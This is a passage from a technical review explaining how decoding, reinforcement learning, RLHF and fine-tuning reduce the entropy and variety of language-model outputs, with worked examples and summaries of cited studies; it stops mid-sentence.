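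More data may fix this only slowly. Cao and colleagues analyse a simplified model that derails whenever it generates a token that occurred only once in its training data. If word frequencies fall as 1/rank^α, the probability of generating such a token shrinks with the number m of training tokens as m^(1/α − 1). They measured α at 1.5 for code, where eight times as much data would halve the probability. For prose they found values close to 1, which makes the exponent almost zero. In real models, the excess entropy shrank moderately with size on code and very slowly on prose, which fits the theory. With an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

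Yoshida and colleagues point out that sampling and argmax decoding are vulnerable to opposite kinds of noise. If the training data were good 100-word stories in which each word had a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake, a perfect model's samples would have ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 would have none. But the most probable story would have no mistakes, because every word is more likely to be right than wrong. Argmax decoding removes such scattered errors, but if a few bad outputs recur in identical form, it can return one of them instead of a good story.

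Braverman and colleagues give a precise way to measure how much argmax decoding oversharpens a model's distribution. They apply temperature to the probabilities of whole texts, raising each to the power 1 + a. Plain sampling is a = 0, and exact argmax is the limit as a goes to infinity. They prove that the value of a with the lowest cross-entropy on human text also makes the entropy of the samples equal to that cross-entropy. If a model is too random, this value is above zero, so some sharpening brings the model closer to human text. Argmax decoding sharpens far beyond that point, giving all but one text a probability of zero and making the cross-entropy infinite.

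Applying temperature to whole texts is impractical to compute, so nucleus sampling, typical decoding and the method in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* are meant to make output less random with less computation and without collapsing its entropy.

Zhang and colleagues change the training instead. Their objective mixes the usual cross-entropy with a reverse cross-entropy, which measures how probable the model's own outputs would be, on average, as human text. Human probabilities are unknown, so in practice they train on human text and give more weight to tokens that the model already assigns high probability. This works because GPT-2 assigns human text a higher average probability than its own samples, so moderately favouring more probable text also moves the model towards human text.

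They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on three kinds of English text. Plain samples from the models trained with the mixture were closer to human text in diversity and scored higher on MAUVE than samples from models with ordinary training, and human judges preferred them more often. The advantage mostly disappeared when they tuned nucleus sampling separately for each model. They also warn against using the reverse term alone, because a model trained on it to convergence would return only the most likely text for each prompt, which is the same effect as argmax decoding.

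## Why does reinforcement learning lower a generator's entropy?

Unlike argmax decoding, reinforcement learning changes a model's probabilities. Researchers call the model in training a *policy*, written π. The reward r(y) for an output y usually comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which texts people would prefer. With *verifiable rewards*, a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the model's code, and typically gives 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

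Part of the entropy loss comes from the training objective itself and would occur even with unlimited computing power. The rest comes from optimizing that objective in small steps with a limited number of samples.

### Maximizing expected reward

The simplest objective is the average reward of the policy's outputs:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y)

The average reward is linear in the probabilities. Suppose a reward model scores answers to the breakfast question, giving coffee 1.0 and both tea and juice 0.9. Moving one percentage point of probability from tea to coffee adds 0.001 to the average reward, whether coffee started at 50 percent or at 98. Because the gain never shrinks, the best policy puts all the probability on coffee. Some deterministic policy is always optimal, because no mixture of outputs can have a higher average reward than its best member. When several outputs tie for the highest reward,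 any mixture of them does equally well, so keeping more than one adds no reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this result *distribution collapse*. They point out that neither a more thorough search for good outputs nor a better reward would prevent it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would still return only the top-ranked text. Expected reward does not penalize a model for dropping tea altogether, whereas maximum-likelihood training does, because the cross-entropy becomes infinite when the model assigns zero probability to an answer that people give.

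Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to want a full distribution even in translation and summarization, where they concede there is a case for wanting only the best output. The distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and the single most probable output is often poor, as Eikema and Aziz found in translation.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

In practice, many training runs subtract a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

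J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which is a reverse KL divergence. Work in this area normally uses natural logarithms, written ln, and the values of β below assume them. The best policy follows in four steps:

1. Write the divergence out and combine the two terms into one sum: J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
2. Define Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), the total that makes the weights in the denominator sum to one.
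3. Define π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The objective becomes J(π) = −β D(π ‖ π*) + β ln Z.
4. The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is π = π*.

Each output thus keeps its reference probability, multiplied by an exponential function of its reward and rescaled. With the human breakfast probabilities as the reference and the rewards above, the optimum is as follows:

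| Penalty strength β | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Entropy (bits) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.49 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.285 | 0.190 | 1.46 | 0.952 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.108 | 1.10 | 0.973 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 0.0008 | 1.000 |

The reference model already earns 0.95 out of a possible 1. Most of its entropy goes in exchange for the last few hundredths.

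β works much like a temperature. If the reward were the reference model's own log-probability, r(y) = ln π_ref(y), the optimum would raise every reference probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescale. That is the sharpening of whole texts that Braverman and colleagues analysed, with a = 1/β, and its limit as β approaches 0 is exact argmax decoding. With any other reward, the same formula sharpens the distribution towards whatever the reward favours.

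Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, which updates a belief using evidence. The reference model is the prior belief, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the updated belief. They argue that the penalty therefore avoids distribution collapse and preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. This is strictly true for any β above zero, because every output the reference model can produce keeps some probability. But in the last row of the table, tea has a probability of only 3 in 100,000, so a corpus drawn from that policy would be hard to tell from one drawn from a fully collapsed policy.

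### Reward gaps and ties

What the optimum looks like at realistic settings is the subject of GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Their main tool is the ratio between the optimal probabilities of two outputs. The total Z cancels, which leaves

ln [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

If the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, the optimal policy makes the one with the higher reward exp(Δ/β) times as probable as the other, where Δ is the difference in reward. With a difference of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, that ratio is more than 10⁴³. Because a reward model's scores are estimates, two equally good stories might receive 0.90 and 0.91 by accident, and at β = 0.001 the optimal policy would write the second one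 22,000 times as often. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus leads to the same exponential.

Verifiable rewards remove such accidental gaps, because all correct answers earn the same reward. The second term in the formula is then zero, and the optimum preserves the reference model's ratio between any two correct answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method with probability 0.30 and by a rare method with probability 0.02, and gets it wrong the rest of the time. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy's probabilities for the two methods approach 0.9375 and 0.0625. Both have roughly tripled, so their ratio is still 15 to 1. No choice of β changes this ratio, so the objective preserves the existing variety among correct answers but doesn't add to it.

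When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which output is more probable after training. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one group of outputs has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while another has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally probable at the optimum when β equals the reward difference divided by the difference in log-probability, 0.25 / 1.90 ≈ 0.13. A larger β favors the first group, and a smaller β favors the second. Both are common only when β is in a narrow range around that value, and a single β used for thousands of prompts can't be in the right range for all of them.

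### Forward and reverse penalties

A popular explanation attributes collapse to the direction of the KL penalty. Textbooks call reverse KL *mode-seeking* and forward KL *mass-covering*. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two separate peaks. Minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, because any probability between the peaks is heavily penalized. Minimizing forward KL stretches the curve over both, because missing either peak incurs a large penalty. By this account, reinforcement learning loses variety because its penalty is a reverse KL, and a forward penalty would help.

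The illustration depends on the bell curve being too simple to match its target. When GX-Chen and colleagues repeated it with a flexible distribution that can give any probability to each outcome, minimizing either divergence recovered both peaks. A language model is also very flexible, so the result depends on the shape of the target. Derivation step 3 shows that the target of penalized reinforcement learning is π*, not the reference model. If π* has one peak, a policy that matches it perfectly has one peak too.

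Reversing the penalty to D(π_ref ‖ π) gives a different target:

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. In the breakfast example, coffee gets 0.707 at β = 0.1, 0.952 at β = 0.01 and 0.995 at β = 0.001. The forward penalty therefore narrows the distribution more slowly, since the share of the lower-rewarded answers shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. At equal β, it does preserve more variety here once the penalty is weak. But it also allows an optimum that is almost deterministic, so the direction of the penalty doesn't settle whether a policy collapses.

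GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, the gradient of the objective with a forward KL penalty is not the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed target. Training with this penalty therefore does not minimize a forward KL, so the textbook properties of forward KL need not apply.

This analysis describes the optimal policy. In practice, a policy might settle on one peak of the target distribution before reaching the optimum, or lack the capacity to match the target, and the mode-seeking account may be partly right in those cases. But the theory shows that if the target itself has collapsed, even perfect training would produce a collapsed policy.

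### How one update changes entropy

Many current runs drop the penalty. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, sets its strength to zero by default. With verifiable rewards and no penalty, every distribution over the correct answers is optimal, from an even spread to a single answer, so the updates determine how much variety remains. Even with a penalty, training can miss the optimum. When GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded the answers "1" and "2" equally, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer.

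Most algorithms for this training are forms of *policy gradient*. They sample outputs from the current policy, compute how much better or worse than expected each one was, and adjust the model in the direction

∇J(π) = E[ Σₜ A ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

The number A is the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the sampled tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

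To see what this does to entropy, consider a simplified policy that stores a separate raw score z for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way. A small change Δz in the scores changes the probability of answer a by π(a) times the amount by which Δz(a) exceeds the average change. Inserting this into the definition of entropy gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log₂ π(a), Δz(a) )

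where the covariance is positive if the scores of probable answers rise more than those of improbable ones. In the simplified policy, the policy gradient changes each score by η π(a) A(a), where η is the learning rate, so

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log₂ π(a), π(a) A(a) )

In Cui and colleagues' summary of the result, entropy falls when probable answers tend to have high advantages, and rises when improbable ones do. In the breakfast example, the average reward is 0.95, so coffee has an advantage of 0.05 and the other two −0.05. One update with η = 1 lowers the entropy by about 0.009 bits. If juice had the reward of 1.0 instead of coffee, the same update would raise the entropy by about 0.005 bits. But as juice became the most common answer, its advantage would start to lower the entropy, and the optimum would again be a single drink.

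A still simpler case is to raise the score of one token k by a small amount ε. The covariance formula then reduces to

ΔH ≈ ε π(k) [surprisal of k − H]

Rewarding a token lowers entropy if the token's surprisal is below the current entropy and raises it if the surprisal is above. For the breakfast question, which has an entropy of 1.49 bits, rewarding coffee (1 bit) lowers entropy, while rewarding tea (1.74) or juice (2.32) raises it. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) builds its theory of GRPO from this single-token case. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits the effect of an actual update into two factors, the advantage and a quantity that depends only on the token and the current probabilities. A negative advantage reverses the effect, so punishing a common wrong answer raises entropy, while punishing a rare one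 lowers it.

Entropy could therefore rise or fall in principle. It usually falls because a pretrained model's more confident answers tend to be better, which makes the covariance positive. Cui and colleagues tested this by recording the covariance and the entropy while training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The covariance and the drop in entropy followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. It was larger on prompts that the model already answered well.

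Reinforcement learning can also raise entropy, for instance when a model learns to act over many steps in an environment. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) explains this with the same covariance identity. The covariance can be negative in that setting, which makes entropy rise.

The formula is an approximation for small updates, and it assumes that changing one answer's score doesn't change the others. In a real network, all answers to all prompts share the same parameters. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that entropy also fell on prompts from other domains, though by less. A formula that treats each prompt separately can't describe this effect. They also found, both in theory and in experiments, that tokens with positive advantages contribute most to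 the collapse.

### The common correct answer pulls ahead

The update rule also causes a loss of variety that the optimum does not require. Each score changes by η π(a) A(a), so when two correct answers have the same advantage, the one the policy samples more often gets the larger increase.

The problem with two correct methods shows how far this can go. If the updates are small and contain no sampling error, it is possible to follow the simplified policy exactly. The table compares its rare method with what the rare method would have if the ratio stayed at 15 to 1, treating all wrong answers as one:

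| Share of correct answers | Common method | Rare method | Rare method at a fixed 15:1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 0.886 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| 99% | 0.985 | 0.005 | 0.062 |

The rare method loses three quarters of its probability even though every use of it earns the full reward. By the end, the ratio is about 200 to 1, and it keeps growing as accuracy approaches 100 percent.

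This effect depends on the algorithm. The *natural policy gradient*, a variant that corrects for how strongly the probabilities respond to each parameter, changes each score by η A(a), without the factor π(a). Equally good answers then receive equal increases, and the ratio stays at 15 to 1. Entropy changes by −η Cov( log₂ π(a), A(a) ) under this rule, so it can still fall, but not through a shift in probability from one correct answer to another. Large networks trained with GRPO match neither idealized rule, so the table shows the mechanism and the direction of the change but doesn't predict its size.

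### Entropy and reward during training

Cui and colleagues also report a regularity in how reward and entropy move together. They trained 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Accuracy R on held-out problems followed the curve

R = −a exp(H) + b

where H is the average next-token entropy in nats, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and data set. Since exp(H) is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, the curve describes accuracy that rises in a straight line as this number falls towards one. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy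 over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different algorithms gave the same curve.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy gains reward by losing entropy, and that accuracy stops improving when no entropy is left. Their curve relating accuracy to entropy fits closely, but it doesn't establish that accuracy can improve only if entropy falls. Both change steadily over the same training run, so a curve would link them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues also note that other model types and training data have shown different patterns.

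Jin and colleagues provide direct evidence that a given gain in accuracy doesn't require a fixed loss of entropy. They added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, still rose, and it ended higher than in the run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and progress stalled early. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 on a programming benchmark to 0.63 on a test of following instructions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other researchers have improved performance by training a model to minimize its entropy. The fitted curve is therefore best read as describing runs in which nobody controls the entropy. Those runs quickly lose most of their entropy, but accuracy can improve without losing that much.

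### Sampling noise

In the cases so far, entropy fell because some answers received higher rewards than others or because the update favoured common answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that, under certain conditions, random sampling lowers entropy even if every answer receives the same reward.

A small example shows the mechanism. If we repeatedly ask the breakfast generator for ten answers and replace its probabilities with the shares in those answers, each drink's share stays the same on average from one round to the next. But the actual shares vary randomly, and a drink that is missing from one round can never come back. The generator therefore almost certainly ends up with only one drink, even though nobody preferred it to the others. The chance that two random answers differ starts at 62 percent and shrinks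 by a tenth per round on average, to an average of 22 percent after ten rounds and 0.3 percent after fifty.

Huang and colleagues study a gentler procedure for language models, *iterative self-distillation*. At each step, the model generates m responses to a prompt, takes one training step towards making those responses more probable, and then generates new ones. This is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every response. Their argument runs as follows:

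1. The average update is zero. Averaged over the model's own outputs, the gradient of the log-probability is Σ π(y) ∇ ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y), which is the gradient of the total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero.
2. Any actual update is based on a finite sample, so it is rarely zero. The parameters take a random walk with no preferred direction, which mathematicians call a martingale.
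3. Suppose entropy is a *concave* function of the parameters along every possible update, so that its graph curves downward like a dome. Steps of equal size in opposite directions then lose more entropy on one side than they gain on the other, and the average entropy after the step is lower than before.

The proof also gives a minimum for the average loss per step:

expected fall in entropy ≥ μ η² F / (2m)

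Here μ measures how strongly entropy curves downward, and F, the trace of the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the log-probabilities respond to the parameters. Halving the learning rate η cuts this bound to a quarter, and doubling the number of samples halves it. One step may raise or lower the entropy, but repeated steps lower it on average as long as the concavity condition holds.

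That condition doesn't always hold. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, which is why the ten-answer version always narrows, but it isn't always concave in the scores a model computes them from. With two possible answers and a separate score for each, it is concave only while the more common answer has a probability below about 82 percent. Above that, small random changes in the scores raise the entropy slightly on average. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that noise alone would lower a language model's entropy at every stage of training. Whether a large network meets the condition has to be tested by experiment.

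In their most telling experiment, Huang and colleagues gave every response a reward of −1, so that training made whatever the model generated less probable. The average update is still zero and its variance is unchanged, so the theorem still predicts that entropy will decline under the concavity condition. This is surprising because common responses are generated more often and therefore penalized more often, which should raise entropy. Entropy can decline overall only if rare, large falls outweigh the frequent small rises. Huang and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Entropy often rose from one step to the next, then dropped sharply, and it declined over the long run. This result is hard to explain by the common account that training keeps reinforcing what the model already prefers. However, the experiments were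 small and used a single random seed, and repeated runs would be especially useful because the large drops are rare.

The proof covers only constant rewards, so extending its conclusion to ordinary reinforcement learning also relies on experiments. Subtracting the average reward from each answer's reward, as GRPO does, makes the updates less noisy. Huang and colleagues compared runs with and without such corrections and found that the corrected runs lost less entropy while reaching a similar training reward. This result would be expected if noise contributes to the entropy loss, but some of the corrections also rescale the updates, so the difference may not be due to noise alone.

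Noise and covariance are separate causes. If every answer has the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy. The effect of noise appears only in the second-order approximation, where it grows with the square of the learning rate. This suggests that covariance matters more while some answers are clearly better than others, and noise matters more in long runs where the remaining answers earn nearly the same reward. No experiment has measured how much each contributes to the drop in entropy in a large training run.

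How much of the entropy loss comes from the objective depends on the kind of reward. A reward model gives nearly every text a slightly different score, so with a weak KL penalty, the distribution that maximizes the objective is narrow. Huang and colleagues prove that when rewards are either 1 or 0, an update that exactly maximizes reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the current policy preserves the proportions among the correct answers. If those proportions change in a real run, the cause is the update rule, the finite samples or the way the network's parameters link one answer to another. A better training method could prevent the resulting loss of entropy without reducing the reward.

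### When the fall in entropy is learning

One objection to treating lower entropy as damage is that some of it has to happen if the model learns anything. There are usually many more ways to be wrong than to be right, so a model that stops making mistakes becomes more predictable. Huang and colleagues make this precise by splitting the entropy according to whether the answer is correct. If ρ is the probability of a correct answer, then

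H = h(ρ) + ρ H(correct) + (1 − ρ) H(wrong)

H(correct) is the entropy among correct answers, H(wrong) is the entropy among wrong ones, and h(ρ) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct, which is at most 1 bit.

Suppose a model answers correctly 40 percent of the time, choosing evenly among 4 correct solutions, and otherwise chooses evenly among 64 wrong ones. Its entropy is 0.97 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.37 bits. If training raises its accuracy to 95 percent and changes nothing else, the entropy falls to 2.49 bits, even though the model still uses all 4 correct solutions equally often. If training had also reduced those 4 solutions to one, the entropy would be 0.59 bits. Total entropy alone can't distinguish a harmless drop in wrong answers from a harmful loss of variety among correct ones.

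In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the entropy among wrong answers was usually several times the entropy among correct ones, so total entropy must fall as accuracy rises. This partly explains the close relation between entropy and accuracy that Cui and colleagues found. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of many training runs, offers some practical support. It describes certain low-entropy runs as "productive sharpening" and reports another run in which entropy did not fall and accuracy fluctuated without a trend. It recommends reading entropy together with results on held-out problems.

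But learning of this kind can't account for everything that researchers observe. If a model only moved probability from wrong answers to correct ones, its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts could not go down. Yet other studies that Huang and colleagues cite report that this chance fell after reinforcement learning, and that the answers became less varied. Jin and colleagues also found that, after training, their model gave higher average token probabilities to both its correct and its wrong answers, and that the gap between the two narrowed. If training only removed wrong answers, we would not expect the model to become more confident in the ones that remained.

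The objection also depends on the task having wrong answers. None of the three breakfast drinks is a mistake, even if a reward model scores coffee slightly higher than tea. When a task does have wrong answers, they may still belong in the data. For example, if a school wants synthetic exam scripts to test its marking software, and 30 percent of real pupils get a question wrong, a generator trained to always answer it correctly no longer matches the human distribution.

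## How much variety do trained generators lose, and how much of it is due to reinforcement learning?

Researchers were training text generators with reinforcement learning years before ChatGPT. Some of these early generators were rewarded for writing text that passed as human, but they still lost variety. Modern chat models go through several stages of training, only some of which use reinforcement learning, so finding which stages reduce variety requires comparing the same model before and after each one.

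### Generators rewarded for passing as human

Generative adversarial networks first succeeded with images. There, the network that tells real images from generated ones, the *discriminator*, also provides a gradient that indicates how to change each pixel slightly to make the image look more real. Text has no equivalent, because no token is a slightly altered "coffee". Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, avoided this problem with reinforcement learning. They treated the generator as a policy that chooses one token at a time, and used the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a text is real as the reward. Training runs as follows:

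1. Train the generator on real text by maximum likelihood, and train the discriminator to distinguish that text from the generator's output.
2. Generate a text. Because the discriminator scores only finished texts, complete the text several times from each token onwards and average the scores of the completions.
3. Use the policy gradient to make tokens with high average scores more probable.
4. Retrain the discriminator on equal amounts of real text and new output, then go back to step 2.

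In principle, this reward discourages collapse. A perfect discriminator gives a text y the score p(y) / [p(y) + q(y)], where p is the human distribution and q the generator's. If the breakfast generator always answers "coffee", that answer scores 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, while "tea" would score 1. But policy gradient training uses only texts that the generator produces, so the higher score for "tea" has no effect once the generator stops producing it.

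Caccia and colleagues found that entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Their evidence is a sudden rise in the generator's cross-entropy on held-out text, but cross-entropy can also rise for reasons other than lost variety. They also report that most official implementations of these generators were prone to extreme mode collapse, which made the published results hard to reproduce.

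SeqGAN's apparent gains in quality did not require reinforcement learning. In the synthetic test with a known oracle, a maximum-likelihood model at temperature 0.4 scored 5.50, while SeqGAN scored 8.74 (lower is better). Because a low temperature reduces variety, Caccia and colleagues ran the models at many temperatures and compared their quality at equal diversity. The maximum-likelihood model beat every generator trained with reinforcement learning, on synthetic data and on news text. At temperature 0.8, for example, its news sentences scored 0.32 on BLEU and 0.41 on Self-BLEU. LeakGAN, a successor to SeqGAN, scored 0.27 and 0.51, so its sentences matched the reference texts less well and resembled one another more.

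Caccia and colleagues tuned the adversarial method more than maximum likelihood. They combined the improvements from several papers into one adversarial generator and tried 300 configurations of it, compared with 50 for maximum likelihood. The best adversarial generators had a very small learning rate and a lot of maximum-likelihood training beforehand, which suggests that adversarial training did best when it changed the model least. FM-GAN, an adversarial generator trained without reinforcement learning, also did worse than maximum likelihood on the news text, so reinforcement learning was not the only problem.

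### Replacing words in human sentences

*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) is closer to the use of generated text as data, because its generator replaces words inside human sentences. To train a model that analyses text, the method hides about 15 percent of the tokens in a passage, and a small generator fills each gap with a token sampled from its predictions. A second network learns to label every token in the passage as original or replaced. Clark and colleagues then discard the generator and adapt the second network to tasks such as detecting paraphrases or judging the sentiment of a review.

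Clark and colleagues normally train the generator by maximum likelihood to predict each hidden token. In one experiment, they instead used reinforcement learning and rewarded the generator when the second network mislabelled its tokens. The generator fills all the gaps at once, so the number of possible combinations is enormous. To keep the problem manageable, they assumed that the label for each filled-in token depends only on that token and the untouched text around it, which let them reward each token separately.

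The resulting generator recovered the original token 58 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a maximum-likelihood generator of the same size. This is fairly accurate for a model that never received direct feedback on which token was correct. The second network trained with this generator outperformed BERT, an earlier model that learns by predicting hidden tokens, but did worse on the later tasks than one trained with the maximum-likelihood generator.

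Clark and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the generator was less accurate, which they attribute mainly to the inefficiency of reinforcement learning with so many tokens to choose from. The second is that the generator put most of its probability on a single token, so its replacements had little variety. Either fault can occur without the other. Suppose the hidden word in "She drank her coffee at breakfast" is "coffee", and people would fill the gap with the usual probabilities for breakfast drinks. A generator that always chooses "coffee" makes the best single guess, but the second network is never trained on "tea" or "juice" as a replacement. A generator can also make varied guesses that are mostly poor.

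No experiment in *ELECTRA* separates the effect of lost variety from that of low accuracy. One could do so by raising the temperature of the reinforcement-learning generator, or by using a maximum-likelihood generator that is also right 58 percent of the time. *ELECTRA* also reports that the second network learned best from generators a quarter to half its own size. Smaller generators are presumably less accurate, which makes low accuracy a less convincing explanation for the weaker results. Lost variety is therefore a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

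### The dispute over chat models

Chat models usually go through *supervised fine-tuning*, which is maximum-likelihood training on example answers, before any reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An early argument about collapse confused the two. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described how OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 kept returning to the same few answers. For example, when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The post's original title attributed this to RLHF. A later correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, explained that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF. OpenAI had instead used the same kind of human feedback data to fine-tune the model on highly rated samples.

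A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared that model with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, and over four prompts that asked for random numbers, no model consistently had the lowest entropy. The reply also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which limits how far entropy can move from the reference model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit. But the reply does not claim that the limit is tight, and with a weak penalty even the optimal policy can be almost deterministic. It also acknowledges that OpenAI's later report on GPT-4 describes an RLHF model with lower entropy and poorer calibration than its base model.

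A commenter objected that next-token entropy was the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI researchers had trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories all ended at a wedding party. Such stories can differ in nearly every sentence, so the entropy at each token may look normal. The commenter also found the poems of text-davinci-003 far more alike than those of text-davinci-002. The post's author had tried to measure similarity of meaning with embeddings, but gave up because similar texts had embeddings that were far apart. Both sides therefore relied on a few prompts and personal impressions, and were partly discussing different quantities.

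The correction shows that a model can collapse without reinforcement learning in the strict sense. Human ratings may still have contributed, because fine-tuning on the highest-rated samples also shifts probability towards outputs that people score highly.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained it further with RLHF, including a KL penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both models at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the fine-tuned model's, both in wording and in the distance between embeddings. Its summaries of different posts were also more alike, but by a much smaller margin. A third measure, which counts how often sentences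 from two outputs contradict each other, showed no meaningful change.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the reward model alone could explain the loss of variety across posts. For each post, they sampled 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. These summaries varied at least as much across posts, in both wording and embedding distance, as ordinary samples from the fine-tuned model. The selection used the same reward model as RLHF, so the narrowing in the RLHF model must have come at least partly from the way reinforcement learning optimizes the reward.

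A stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality and the variety of the summaries, which counts against the reply's argument that the penalty protects entropy. The formula for the optimal policy also implies that a stronger penalty preserves more variety, so these runs probably didn't reach that optimum.

This is good evidence that RLHF can remove variety that remains after supervised fine-tuning, but it has limits. In early tests on models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no clear difference in variety between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, work poorly on long answers. They also used the fine-tuned model as the baseline, so their results don't show any variety that fine-tuning had already removed.

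### Variety after each stage of training

Later studies began from the base model. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the *branching factor*, which converts average next-token entropy into an effective number of choices, as perplexity does for cross-entropy. In the Llama models they tested, the base model's branching factor was roughly two to five times that of the post-trained version. At the start of an answer, the difference could be as large as 12 versus 1.2, or 3.6 bits versus 0.3. Even halving the branching factor removes one bit per token, which adds up to 100 bits over a hundred tokens.

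Some narrowing within a text does not come from post-training. The branching factor usually fell as an answer grew longer, even in base models and even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again. Cao and colleagues, however, had found that entropy rose with length in base models. The decoding method may explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a limit of 90 percent, which excludes many of the odd tokens that Cao and colleagues blame for the rise.

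To find out which training stage matters most, Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of publicly released intermediate versions of several models on a story-writing task. Some of these models were trained with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its goal is similar to that of RLHF, but it doesn't use a separate reward model or fresh samples from the policy. In one set of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Training the fine-tuned model further with either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Kirk and colleagues used, lowered it to 2.17. Supervised fine-tuning thus accounted for 90 percent of the total fall in the model trained with PPO.

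That proportion varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3 percent and DPO by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO reduced it more, by 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for supervised fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model towards predictable continuations that the base model already contains. They had a base model generate answers, but a smaller post-trained model supplied the next word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these insertions came early in the text, and the base model's branching factor then fell. This suggests that a few assistant-style opening words can make a base model much more predictable, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the total loss of variety this explains.

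Karouzos and colleagues carried out the most detailed comparison, in 2026, with 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3. The developers of Olmo 3 released three separate lines of models from one base model:

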